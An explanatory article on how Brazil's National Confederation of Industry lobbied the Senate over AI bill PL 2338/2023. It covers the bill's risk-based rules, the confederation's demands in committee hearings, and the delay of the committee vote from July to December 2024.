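# The Brazilian National Confederation of Industry's lobbying on the AI bill PL 2338/2023

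## The bill, the Senate committee and the confederation

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill on the use of artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. It will become Brazil's first general law on AI if the Chamber of Deputies approves it and the president of the republic signs it. The National Confederation of Industry (Confederação Nacional da Indústria, CNI), which represents the country's industrial employers, was one of several organisations that tried to shape the text. During 2024 it asked senators for more time and for lighter duties on companies.

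### What the bill does

The text began with a commission of jurists that the Senate presidency set up in 2022 to draft a replacement for the AI bills already before the Senate. Its members approved their report on 1 December of that year, according to the commission's minutes (Senado Federal, 2022). Pacheco's bill adopted most of their draft. In *Parecer*, his report as the senator in charge of the bill, Eduardo Gomes (2024) counted 45 articles in nine chapters, covering principles, the rights of affected people, risk classes, company governance, civil liability, incident reporting and penalties. Earlier bills were much shorter. PL 21/2020, which came from the Chamber, had ten articles and left the rules to the bodies that already supervised each sector.

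The version the Senate passed applies to three kinds of "AI agent": developers, distributors and deployers (the companies or public bodies that put a system to use). According to *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, an outline by the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, the law would not cover private non-commercial use, national defence, research and testing before launch, or the moderation of online content.

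An agent's obligations depend on its system's risk. Agents classify their own systems through a preliminary assessment before the systems go on the market or into use, and the authorities can revise the result. The assessment is compulsory for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

| Risk class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Autonomous weapons; predicting crime from personality traits; ranking people for access to public policies | Ban |
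| High | Control of electricity or water supply; hiring, promotion and dismissal; student admissions; medical diagnosis; self-driving vehicles | Impact assessment, testing, documentation, human oversight |
| Low or minimal | Most simple systems | Few duties |

The central duty for a high-risk system is the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's effects on people and how the agent reduces the risks. Agents must also test the system, correct bias and decide how much human supervision the system needs. For generative AI, duties include labelling synthetic content and, where the model poses systemic risk, publishing a description of it and a summary of its training data. Developers must also disclose the copyrighted works they use and pay the owners, who may refuse to allow the use. Penalties include warnings, fines and being suspended or banned from processing data.

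The bill gives people affected by AI systems two tiers of rights. Everyone has the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to privacy, and to protection from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Only people affected by a high-risk system can demand an explanation of a decision, contest it and ask for a human to review it. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide to the bill from the federation of industries of Minas Gerais state, concedes that this leaves people with weaker guarantees when a system outside the high-risk class affects them. It still defends the limit, because human review of every automated decision could be very expensive for companies. It adds that Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The high-risk classification also triggers most of the expense for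 companies.

A new National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD), would enforce the law. Sectoral regulators, such as the agencies for health products, telecommunications and aviation, would write the rules for their own industries, and the ANPD would cover activities that no sectoral regulator supervises. The system would also include a council for cooperation among regulators and a council of experts. The executive branch would decide which agencies take part and who sits on the councils. It has since sent Congress a separate bill to create the SIA, and Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) described that bill as a complement to PL 2338/2023.

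### How the bill moves

Ordinary bills can pass through several standing committees, but for AI the Senate created a single temporary one, the CTIA, on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request. According to a note in the Senate's records, the members elected Carlos Viana president and Marcos Pontes vice-president at the first meeting two days later, and Viana named Gomes rapporteur. Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, proposed replacing Pacheco's bill with a text of 22 articles that included a chapter on public funding for AI research and training.

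The rapporteur has the most influence over the wording. Senators file amendments, and the rapporteur recommends accepting each one in full, accepting it in part or rejecting it. He then writes a report, usually with a substitute text, which is a full new draft that replaces the original. If he changes his mind or new amendments arrive, he files a supplement to the report with another draft. Gomes did this several times, which is why the bill has so many versions.

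Committee members can slow this down by asking for *vista*, time to study a report before voting on it, or by filing a motion to postpone the discussion or the vote. The committee's chair granted *vista* more than once, according to a supplement to Gomes's report in the Senado Federal's files.

Once a committee has approved a report, the bill goes to the plenary, the full Senate, and an urgency motion gets it there faster. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official file, shows that the plenary changed little, so anyone who wanted to change the bill in the Senate had to do it in the CTIA, before Gomes finished writing. The committee's substitute was formally an amendment, number 199, and senators filed 45 more in the plenary. The senator who had filed 14 of them withdrew those, the Senate adopted none of the other 31, and party leaders dropped every request for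 a separate vote on a single amendment. The text that passed on 10 December was the committee's, apart from an adjustment to the wording of one article.

Both the committee and the plenary voted symbolically. Brasil de Fato's report on the committee stage explained that members do not register individual votes when the parties have a deal. Accounts of the plenary result therefore differ. Jornal Empresas & Negócios called it unanimous, Congresso em Foco named three senators who spoke against, and the Senate's file, which is the best authority, lists four: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. There was no roll call to show which senators sided with industry on the final text.

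The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. The Chamber can approve, reject or amend it. An amended bill returns to the Senate, which decides on the final text before the president signs or vetoes it. In a transcript published by the Senado Federal, a speaker in the CTIA told colleagues who complained of haste that the legislative process was only beginning. A special committee also took up the bill in the Chamber. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Luísa Canziani as the committee's president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and schedules public hearings from June to September 2025.

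In June 2026, Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote on the bill and wanted an agreement with the Senate first. By July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, now with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

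### The confederation

CNI is the top level of a three-level system of employers' organisations. Companies in one branch of industry form a local employers' union, the unions of a state form a federation, and the 27 federations form CNI. FIEMG, whose guide to the bill appears above, is one of these federations. Ricardo Alban, a businessman from Bahia, has been CNI's president since 2023.

Besides lobbying, CNI runs SENAI, a national network of vocational schools and institutes that do applied research for companies, and IEL, which places interns, trains managers and connects firms with universities. A levy on industrial payrolls pays for much of SENAI's work. SENAI and IEL give CNI technical staff and a standing in debates about skills and innovation that a purely political association would lack. CNI also has a direct stake in the bill's rules because SENAI's institutes develop their own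 technology.

CNI's best-known political instrument is the Legislative Agenda of Industry, a yearly list of the bills that matter most to the sector. Agência Senado (2025) reported that CNI has coordinated the Agenda since 1995, together with the state federations, sector associations and national unions. Congress launched the 30th edition in a formal joint session, an occasion few interest groups are given, at the request of Senator Tereza Cristina and three deputies. CNI counts the 2017 labour reform, the 2020 sanitation law and the tax reform begun in 2023 among the demands it has won, though each had other powerful backers.

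CNI also speaks at public hearings. In September 2024 one of its lawyers, Christina Aires Correa Lima, represented Alban at a CTIA hearing on self-regulation and good practice.

Most of the companies CNI represents buy AI rather than sell it. A factory may use it to inspect parts, predict machine failures, plan deliveries or sort job applications, usually with software written by another firm. The bill would make that factory a deployer, with duties of its own. FIEMG's guide tells industrial companies to start preparing their internal processes now to avoid penalties. Its list of high-risk uses includes several that an ordinary employer might have, especially in recruitment and dismissal.

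This gives CNI reason to care about some parts of the bill more than others. A manufacturer gains from a short high-risk list, low paperwork costs, and being supervised by the agency that already inspects its products rather than by a second authority. It has less at stake in the copyright rules, which fall mainly on those who train large models, or in disputes over social media content. A December 2024 explainer in Congresso em Foco reported both fear of "excessive regulation" and resistance to liability for content. The first complaint fits industry's position far better than the second. The interests of manufacturers and developers overlap, though, because companies that build AI into vehicles, medical devices or machine tools are developers as well, and CNI represents them too.

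### What lobbyists have to disclose

Brazil has no lobbying law, so an organisation that wants to influence a bill does not have to register, report its meetings with legislators or publish what it spends. In an opinion article for Congresso em Foco, Flavio Carvalho Britto and Bianca Gomes noted that the constitution requires publicity in public administration and that the country has an access-to-information law, but argued that much remains undisclosed, including who pays for officials' travel to corporate events abroad. A 2021 decree obliges senior officials of the federal executive to publish their meetings with private interests, but it does not bind Congress, where the AI bill took shape.

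The *Nota de Técnica* from Rede de Advocacy Colaborativo, a civil-society network that wants regulation, calls lobbying a legitimate activity of unions, companies and NGOs. The evidence on PL 2338/2023 is limited to hearing transcripts, amendments with their authors' names, Gomes's successive drafts, and any position papers CNI chose to publish. No register covers private meetings or draft wording that a lobbyist hands to a senator's staff.

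An amendment by Senator Laércio Oliveira would have given three seats in the SIA to confederations of employers, a category that includes CNI. Gomes's report names Oliveira and describes the purpose as bringing the productive sector's knowledge into the system. The amendment cannot be traced beyond Oliveira, and no rule required him to disclose whether anyone outside the Senate had suggested it.

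A bill to change this has been in Congress for almost twenty years. The Chamber passed it in 2022, and it reached the Senate that December as PL 2914/2022. A companion bill on lobbying, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2021* (2021), has the same number as the AI bill but does not concern AI. Lobbyists also gave their views on PL 2914, and a CNI lawyer was among the guests at hearings in August 2023. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2914, de 2022* (2022) lists senators' amendments on a register of lobbyists, electronic diaries, records of the documents presented at meetings, and hospitality. Marina Atoji of Transparência Brasil, a watchdog group, told Congresso em Foco that the bill was weak because it did not make equal access a guiding principle or gather information about lobbyists in one place.

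The Senate's transparency committee approved a substitute text for the lobbying bill on 18 December 2024, eight days after the plenary passed the AI bill. The rapporteur was Izalci Lucas, an alternate member of the CTIA who had filed amendments to the AI bill. The lobbying bill then went to the constitution and justice committee, where Efraim Filho, who had also filed amendments to the AI bill, became rapporteur in February 2025. The official file shows two new amendments in March 2025 and no formal step after that.

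The lobbying law came up again at the end of 2026. On 28 November, Shores (2026) reported in *O que dizem executivos do lobby sobre uma lei* that Efraim Filho would hear specialists before choosing between a leaner law and a stricter one. A day later, Shores (2026) reported Senator Alessandro Vieira's warning that the lack of a law leaves a grey zone for lawyers and consultants, in *Falta de lei do lobby causa problemas nos Três Poderes*. Rogério Marinho, a candidate for the Senate presidency, has called a vote essential, but the bill was still stuck in committee as of 3 December, according to Luísa Carvalho (2026) in *'É essencial votar lei do lobby', diz candidato à presidência do Senado*.

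## What CNI asked the Senate to change

The best evidence of CNI's demands is its representatives' public testimony to the CTIA. Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes, SENAI's director of technology and innovation, spoke for CNI at a hearing on risk classification on 1 July 2024. CNI lawyer Christina Aires set out the legal objections on 4 September. She described her proposals as possible solutions that CNI was still checking with its member sectors.

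CNI also criticised the bill in writing, apparently in a note from early July, but searches did not find the text. In Senado Federal's *21ª* (2024), the transcript of the committee's meeting on 9 July, Senator Izalci Lucas said he had a CNI report with him and agreed with it that the bill would make innovation harder. He also objected that article 1 regulates the technology itself, while other countries regulate its uses, but did not say whether he took that argument from the report. Later, the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, complained that an institution had published a note attacking all of the committee's work after he had met nine of its ten points. He did not name the institution, but he probably meant CNI, because the committee's president, Carlos Viana, had given the same count when he answered Izalci. The report and the note may be the same document.

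Jefferson Gomes mentioned a white paper about the bill's restrictions that 650 business people had written with CNI. Other business groups also lobbied in writing. Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), for example, was a submission from 24 organisations.

### The case from competitiveness

Jefferson Gomes said little about individual articles at the July hearing, transcribed in Senado Federal's *17ª* (2024). He argued that Brazil will not make AI chips and that three or four places in the world develop most applications. Everyone else can only be an early user, he said, and those who start sooner compete better. He concluded that restricting adoption would hurt Brazil where it still had a chance to compete. He gave the example of a company in Santa Catarina that leads the world in gears for starter motors, a product he expected to disappear within five years. He said the company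 would need AI to find another business.

He also said that Brazil was by far the most restrictive of 37 countries. He showed a slide of projects from a network of 89 researchers and said the bill's approach would block every project on it, but he did not say which article would do this. The draft banned some uses outright but allowed high-risk systems to operate if companies met their duties.

Viana had rejected the priority behind this argument three weeks earlier. He opened a Senate debate on 11 June by saying that regulation should focus on the well-being of the people AI affects rather than on productivity alone, according to Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024).

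### Regulating from market entry

At the September hearing, transcribed in Senado Federal's *22ª* (2024), Aires objected to a law that begins by saying it will regulate the conception and development of technology. She said CNI's innovation director had compared this to writing a program with a regulator sitting beside him. She wanted the law to apply only once a product reached the market. CNI wanted an exemption for the development of all systems, not just those built purely for research.

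Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer and guest lecturer at a law school in Vitória, similarly argued at the same hearing that because the draft covered the testing phase, when developers expect and look for failures, a company could be penalized for errors that its own tests had caught. He recommended copying article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts testing before a system goes on the market. He accepted that developers should still design with the rules in mind so that the finished system complied. Aires likewise said that the disagreement was about when the requirements took effect.

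Supporters of regulation thought market entry was too late for the rules to start. The digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that responsibility has to begin with conception and design, or the law would end up endorsing structural discrimination. For example, a team might train a hiring tool on biased records long before anyone sells it. A rule that starts at market entry could address part of this problem by making the developer show how it built and tested the system, but it would not help people harmed in earlier trials.

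One of Jefferson Gomes's own examples shows why trials matter. One of his doctoral students had developed a robot that worked beside people and slowed down when their pupils, sweat and heartbeat indicated that they were nervous. The project had to pass the ethics committee of FAPESP, São Paulo's state research foundation. Research ethics rules covered that trial, but a company testing a similar robot in its own factory might not have to answer to an outside committee.

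On 4 July the rapporteur highlighted the point about development in CNI's complaint and said the two sides needed to reach an agreement, according to Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024). At the same meeting he recommended rejecting most of the amendments to the opening articles because he thought the articles' scope had to stay broad to protect people's rights.

### Fewer systems and closed lists

CNI accepted regulation based on risk but complained that companies could not tell which risks the bill meant. Aires asked for three changes to the articles on classification:

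- The law should deal only with high-risk systems and leave out everything else, which she said was most AI.
- The lists of regulated uses should be exhaustive.
- The text should also say what is not high-risk, as article 6 of the EU law does.

She added that the bill should set general duties for high-risk systems and leave the details to sectoral regulators, because the right safeguards depend on the use, the type of system and the size of the company.

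Ana Bialer, a consultant to the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, explained at the July hearing that article 14 of the draft gave an open list of high-risk uses. The SIA would be able to add more under a further set of criteria. A company could ask the authorities to take its system off the list, but the draft gave no criteria for deciding. The EU law, by contrast, exempts systems that only carry out a narrow procedure, improve work a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare a task.

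Patricia Peck, a lawyer on the national cybersecurity committee, pointed out that AI investments run for years and that, under an open list, a later reclassification could add new controls to a system or even make it illegal. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the startup Talisman IA, said a company could be fined R$50 million or 2% of its revenue, whichever was higher.

The main objection to a closed list is that it would soon be out of date. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who campaign for the right to communication, wrote in Brasil de Fato that the law would then cover only the systems named in it and leave out new ones. They also warned against adding more exceptions, since strict duties achieve little if they apply to few systems.

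Aires argued that the duties should be flexible because a statute cannot keep up with a technology whose uses can change weekly. The same reasoning counts against fixing the list of systems in the statute. Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-president and an ally of industry on most points, wanted to keep risk categories out of the statute and have a committee update them, because what is high-risk today may be low-risk tomorrow. The European precedent also only partly supports CNI, because article 7 of the EU law lets the European Commission add high-risk uses.

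CNI also wanted to cut back the preliminary assessment. Aires said companies should need one only when the risk was in doubt, because with a clear list everyone would already know what they had to do. Prado said the draft required both the developer and the deployer of every system to assess it formally and keep the record for five years. He expected nearly all software to include AI eventually, so a company would need a department just to document its everyday programs.

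Prado also raised the objection that a company cannot know a system's risk without assessing it first. He answered that Brazil's data protection law puts duties on high-risk processing without requiring a formal assessment of every use of data, so companies could choose their own method of judging risk. That would save money, but if a company wrongly decided it had no doubts about a system's risk, the regulator would have no record to check.

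### A factory system under both versions

Aires's main example was a system in which machines communicate only with each other, with no personal data and no contact with people. She said all of industry feared new governance duties for such systems. One example would be a camera that inspects welds on car bodies and sends the results to the welding robots, which adjust the next weld. Another of Jefferson Gomes's students had used machine vision to check car welds. The table compares CNI's proposal with the July 2024 draft as witnesses described it.

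| Stage | July 2024 draft | CNI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | The law already applies | The law does not apply |
| Start of use | Developer and factory each assess the system and keep the record for five years | No assessment, since nobody doubts the risk is low |
| Normal operation | Probably few further duties | Outside the law |
| Evidence of danger appears | The SIA can add the use to the high-risk list | Congress has to change the list |

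The weld camera would probably not have counted as high-risk under the draft. Courtney Lang of ITI, an American technology trade association, noted in September that article 14 already excluded systems that did not decide an outcome, an operation or access to an essential service. The camera influences an operation, so that exclusion might not cover it, but weld inspection does not resemble the listed high-risk uses. The factory would then not have to carry out the algorithmic impact assessment or meet the other high-risk duties. CNI's proposal would mainly have spared it paperwork and possible penalties during testing. The benefit for one camera is modest, but a large manufacturer may run hundreds of such systems.

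A system without personal data can still be dangerous. If the camera misses bad welds, the car may fail in a crash. Aires herself said industry uses these systems to make products safe for consumers. Costa-Ribeiro answered this kind of concern by saying that the Civil Code and the consumer code already make companies pay for the damage they cause. But that compensation comes after an accident, and the preliminary assessment is meant to find the problem beforehand.

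### Who should write and enforce the rules

CNI did not want companies to answer to two authorities. Aires proposed giving each question to the agency with the most expertise in it, which she said was the practice in the United States. She argued that a single authority would not have the staff or money to regulate everyone. She also feared that different agencies would set different rules for the same technology and so distort competition.

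That last fear also supports having a coordinator, because if the health and telecommunications agencies each write rules for similar software, someone has to reconcile them. Senator Rogério Carvalho, of the governing Workers' Party, praised the draft on 9 July for sharing the work between the ANPD and the other agencies. Bialer said the ANPD was chosen because so much AI processes personal data. The rapporteur said he had already balanced the coordinator's powers against those of the sectoral regulators. He also rejected governance amendments that singled out particular industries, on the grounds that a general law should leave such rules to the sectoral authorities.

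Within each sector, CNI favoured supervised self-regulation, in which companies write codes of practice and a public regulator oversees them. Aires said this would keep companies and the regulator in regular contact, so the rules could change with the technology. The July draft already recognised international standards and certification as forms of self-regulation, but she wanted it to state more clearly when self-regulation would apply.

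A member of the public from Rondônia asked the hearing how self-regulation would guarantee ethical conduct. Aires replied that the regulator would be much closer to how companies used AI and could fight abuse better than a fixed law. She did not say what would happen to a company that ignored its own code. Later that year, André Fernandes, a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato that good practices were useful but that AI had already caused enough harm to justify stronger governance. He objected to turning rules into good practices.

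CNI had more support for its view that the law should avoid technical detail. The IAB, the Brazilian lawyers' institute, said in its opinion on the July draft that rules based on technological standards quickly become obsolete, and recommended regulating use through general principles. But it also called for quick enforcement and guaranteed rights for users.

### Lighter rules for innovation

Aires wanted easier rules for the companies, universities and research centres supported by the Innovation Law, a federal law that promotes research and its use in industry. She cited articles 218 and 219 of the constitution, on science and the domestic market. She argued that innovation produces the jobs and taxes that pay for social rights, so a bill that stifled innovation would undermine the rights it promised. She also wanted incentives to keep trained people in Brazil.

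The proposal had a public purpose, but it would also have helped CNI's own network, since SENAI's institutes do this kind of research. Its effect would depend on how far the exemption extended, which Aires did not specify. An exemption for experiments in a university laboratory would be narrow. If it still applied when the technology entered commercial use, a hiring system could avoid safeguards because a research centre had helped to build it. Valente and Martins's warning about exceptions applies most strongly here, because companies can describe many AI projects as innovation.

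### Worker protection

Valente and Martins accused CNI of trying to remove the bill's protections for workers. They wrote that CNI had joined technology companies already campaigning for lighter duties and added this demand. At the time, the draft included measures to reduce the risk of mass dismissals and ensure human review of automated decisions affecting workers. Under an amendment by Senator Fabiano Contarato that the rapporteur had partly accepted, a council would also work with the labour ministry to study AI's effects on the workforce and limit the harm to workers.

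Their article is an opinion piece and cites no CNI document. At the September hearing, Aires did not ask senators to delete any worker protections. The subject came up when a man from the Federal District asked for a guarantee that AI would remain a tool and not replace workers. She acknowledged that the constitution protects workers against mechanisation, and said that the best protection was training workers to move to other jobs and use the new tools. She also repeated a saying that people who know how to use AI, rather than AI itself, will replace workers.

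Her answer is consistent with the critics' account but does not prove it. An organisation that considers training the best protection may well see little need for legal limits on dismissals, and CNI provides such training itself through SENAI. But it is possible to support both training and legal limits. Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio, who did not defend the draft, told the same hearing that the bill needed a whole section on preparing Brazilians for future work. Training helps workers whose jobs are changing, but it does not help a worker whom a faulty system has selected for dismissal and who needs someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

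## How the committee vote slipped from July to December 2024

In June 2024 Carlos Viana, the CTIA's president, wanted the committee to vote on the AI bill before the Senate's July recess, but it did not vote until 5 December. CNI pressed for changes during those months, as did technology companies, artists and senators who feared that the bill would restrict speech online. The bill was already behind schedule by then. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* described the December vote as a year later than planned.

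### More hearings in June

Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, presented his report on 18 June. Viana opened that meeting, transcribed in Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), by saying he had been trying for three weeks to get the report before the committee, whose mandate ran out in August. Speakers at earlier hearings had already sent in 40 amendments, he said, and he saw no good reason for the same sector, which he did not name, to send 40 or 50 more.

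Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-president, still asked for more hearings. He said the earlier ones had dealt with Pacheco's original bill, and Gomes's draft was so different that people who had testified about the first text were now unsure about the second. He also thought Brazil could wait, then copy what worked in other countries and avoid what failed. He compared this to how he used to drive in fog on the BR-101 highway at night, following a bus because its driver knew the road. He added that many of the private-sector people in the room would raise their hands if he asked who wanted another hearing.

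Senator Laércio Oliveira supported him and wanted the hearings to take place before Gomes read out the report. Oliveira had filed almost 30 amendments. He said that many people had visited his office in the previous ten days to talk about AI, and that when someone brings him an idea he likes, he turns it into an amendment and passes it to the rapporteur. He did not name his visitors.

The government's side wanted to move faster. Jaques Wagner, its leader in the Senate, asked for a committee vote before the recess. Fabiano Contarato, of the governing Workers' Party, pointed out that the Senate had already extended the committee's term twice and heard more than 80 guests. As a compromise, Gomes read his report that day, the members took *vista*, and the new hearings followed.

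Gomes accepted this with some irritation. He did not mind late amendments from people who had only just noticed the bill, but he found it strange that groups that had attended all the hearings were now asking for extensions. He wanted every company and association to put its name to its proposals, and told those who wanted no regulation to say so. But he also admitted that he did not fully agree with the text he was about to read out, because parts of it were still under negotiation, so the extra time suited him too.

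Pontes had asked for five hearings, but Viana fitted all the invited speakers into three, on 1, 2 and 3 July. CNI's Jefferson Gomes spoke at the first. At the third, according to Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Viana announced that there would be no more hearings and said that the bar association and federal prosecutors supported the report. Gomes compared the process to a 400-metre hurdles race in which some people wanted to put all the hurdles in the last 100 metres.

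### The meeting of 9 July

On 4 July Gomes read out a revised text, and Viana set the committee vote for 9 July, hoping to meet Pacheco's request for a plenary vote in the week of 15 July. Senado Federal's transcript shows that Gomes was already annoyed with groups that settled a point with him and then reopened it. He said that if groups refused to move forward on what they had agreed, that was stalling or a boycott. In the same speech he named CNI when discussing the rules on development, but did not accuse it of this.

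Senator Esperidião Amin, who was not on the committee, also came on 4 July, worried that the bill was including matters that belonged in other laws. He said Gomes had reassured him, but that he would wait to see the final text.

The committee met for an hour on 9 July and did not vote. The meeting began with a dispute over procedure. Marcos Rogério, a leading opposition senator, argued that Viana had granted a second *vista* on 4 July without a quorum, which made it void. Viana replied that he had only allowed more time and had not granted *vista*.

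Viana then said there was no hurry and announced that he would not hold the vote, according to the Federal Senate's transcript. He called this his own decision as president. He had told Gomes that morning that they could not vote. He wanted to clear up every disputed point first, though he thought most had already been debated. He blamed much of the controversy on people who used claims of censorship to attract attention and make money on social media.

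Izalci Lucas spoke next and congratulated Viana on the decision. He cited CNI's report on the harm to innovation, saying that CNI also represented the technology sector to some extent. He asked the committee to wait until after the recess and noted that the OECD had spent five years discussing the subject. He suspected that the hurry had more to do with the Supreme Court and the electoral court than with AI.

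Viana agreed to allow more time but was much less sympathetic to CNI. He said he would not name any confederation, but "that confederation" had presented ten points, the committee had met nine, and the tenth had now become a controversy. He said the various sectors would try to control the bill if senators let them. Izalci replied that the committee should not regulate people without listening to them. Viana said the committee had heard every sector. "But they weren't satisfied," Izalci answered. When Viana said he had extended the deadline out of respect for senators, Izalci insisted that he was speaking as a senator himself.

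Gomes gave the same count later in the meeting when he complained about the note from an unnamed institution. Neither he nor Viana listed the ten points, so the figure is hard to check. It is also hard to reconcile with CNI's testimony in September, when Christina Aires still objected to several parts of the bill. Gomes may have counted points as met where he had changed the wording but CNI still wanted more.

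Izalci then clarified that he had cited CNI only because he had its report in front of him. He said several other associations had the same concerns, including Brasscom, which represents information technology and communications companies.

Viana had already called off the vote when Izalci spoke, so the speech did not cause the postponement. CNI's complaints may still have contributed, because Viana and Gomes clearly knew about them before the meeting.

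Gomes wanted to wait because, he said, a text approved that day would sit idle through the recess and then go to the Chamber. About ten matters from the Senate were stuck there, he said, because the two houses had not agreed on how to handle them. One was a bill on video-on-demand services that the Senate had passed unanimously. Viana thought that a very controversial text would fail in the plenary or in the Chamber.

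Other senators accepted the delay but did not want it to last. Rogério Carvalho, from the government's side, asked for the necessary adjustments and then an end to this stage, so that Brazil would not fall behind again. Pontes praised Viana's decision but said the committee could not keep debating endlessly.

### From July to November

Viana did not set a new date on 9 July. Brazil was due to hold municipal elections in October, and Gomes mentioned at the meeting that Viana was preparing to run for mayor of Belo Horizonte. Pontes had already been chairing most of the hearings. Viana did not give the elections as a reason for postponing the vote, but they made the committee less likely to return to the bill quickly. When he chaired the committee again on 28 November, he said he had been away for almost five months.

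The pause gave CNI more time to settle its proposals, and Aires welcomed it when she testified on 4 September. It is less clear whether CNI had asked for it. Nobody at the meetings of 9 July, 28 November or 5 December said CNI had asked to postpone the vote, and on 9 July Izalci made the request in his own name. CNI may have asked in writing or in private, and no lobbying register would show that.

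Gomes read out another text on 28 November, 470 days after the committee first met. By his count, in Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he had produced one preliminary draft and four reports, the committee had received five extensions, and senators had filed 149 amendments. He said the extensions responded to appeals from every sector of society for more time, but also that the affected sectors had been slow to take the bill seriously.

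Marcos Rogério had filed two motions, one to postpone the discussion and one to postpone the vote. Viana declared both moot. He also ruled out any further *vista*, gave senators until 2 December to file amendments, and set the vote for 3 December. In those few days, the number of amendments rose from 149 to 198.

Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation that belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, published its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) on the day of the planned vote. It supported the text of 28 November, although it thought the new version had weakened workers' rights. It urged senators not to give in to "powerful sectors of industry", meaning both traditional manufacturers and the large technology platforms.

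### Two more days in December

The committee did not vote on 3 December either. Opposition and government senators objected to two points in the report, and Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*. He had filed another supplement that day. The official agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), shows that committee staff added it at 12.40 and marked the meeting as postponed shortly after four.

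The deal that followed suggests online speech was the main obstacle. Gomes removed internet platforms' systems from the high-risk list and cut several passages about information integrity, but kept it as a general principle, which allowed both sides to accept the result. Marcos Rogério told Brasil de Fato he had feared the deleted passages would harm freedom of expression. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said the removed provision was somewhat confusing and that cutting it had not damaged the principle.

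On 5 December the committee approved the report in a symbolic vote and backed two urgency motions to speed it to the plenary. Before the vote, Gomes thanked organisations that had supported his work. According to Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he said CNI had "indicated convergence with the text" and made recommendations. He also thanked Fiesp, the São Paulo industry federation, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which had spent the year arguing for stricter rules. Izalci, who had warned in July that the bill would hold back innovation, thanked Gomes for accepting ten amendments and said the text now dealt with his concerns.

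Pacheco had hoped for a plenary vote that same week. The plenary approved the urgency motion on 5 December, but senators said they wanted more time to read the committee's text, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024). They passed the text on 10 December.

### CNI's allies and their aims

CNI had the most in common with the technology associations. Izalci said that Brasscom shared CNI's worry about innovation, and the Fórum Empresarial had made its own submission. But the groups' interests were not identical, since Brasscom's members sell technology and most of CNI's buy it.

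The large platforms had a further quarrel with the bill. A Brasil de Fato news report from just before the planned vote of 3 December named Google and Meta together with CNI as opponents of the text. Data Privacy Brasil's note helps to separate their aims. It listed three changes that industry was seeking:

- deleting the chapter on copyright;
- freeing more stages of development and prototyping from basic impact assessment commitments;
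- deleting a rule on algorithms that manage what people see online in order to hold their attention.

The note did not say which companies wanted which change or mention CNI. The second change closely matches CNI's request that the law apply only once a product reaches the market. The other two mattered more to the platforms.

Opposition senators gave CNI its most useful support in the committee, but many of them cared about a different issue, online speech. Marcos Rogério feared that rules on the reliability of information would create a "ministry of truth", with the government deciding what was accurate. Izalci, by contrast, said on 9 July that he would not talk about fake news or control of the media, and complained that this argument was crowding out the discussion of AI in industry and health care. The dispute helped to delay a bill that CNI wanted to change, but it also took up time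 that senators could have spent on industrial uses of AI.

Artists opposed the technology companies on copyright. The singer Marisa Monte spoke for the cultural sector at the hearing on 3 July. On 5 December, Randolfe Rodrigues read out the names of well-known musicians, actors and writers who had signed a letter backing Gomes's report.

### Competing explanations for the delay

In the most critical account, a Brasil de Fato opinion piece, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins wrote that the committee had tried to vote on Gomes's report and failed because of lobbying by technology companies and CNI and resistance from the right and far right. Several pieces of evidence support their account. Oliveira described turning visitors' ideas into amendments, Gomes accused unnamed groups of stalling, and Izalci had CNI's report with him when he asked for more time. But none of this shows how much CNI's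 lobbying mattered compared with the fight over online speech. Viana talked about that fight at length on 9 July, and it seems to have caused the 3 December delay almost on its own.

Viana and Gomes gave more flattering reasons for the postponement, citing the need for consensus and the risk that the bill would get stuck in the Chamber. Both had an interest in making the delay look like good judgement rather than weakness. Gomes said on 9 July that first the opposition and later the government could have pushed the bill through, but neither had. He did not say whether he had enough votes that day. Because the committee did not vote in July, there is no tally to show whether Viana was avoiding a defeat or trying to build a larger majority.

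Gomes's worry about the Chamber was reasonable, given the bills he listed, but it does not explain why the committee waited until late November. The recess accounts for only part of the delay. Viana's absence, the municipal elections and the continuing negotiations over the text probably account for some of the rest.

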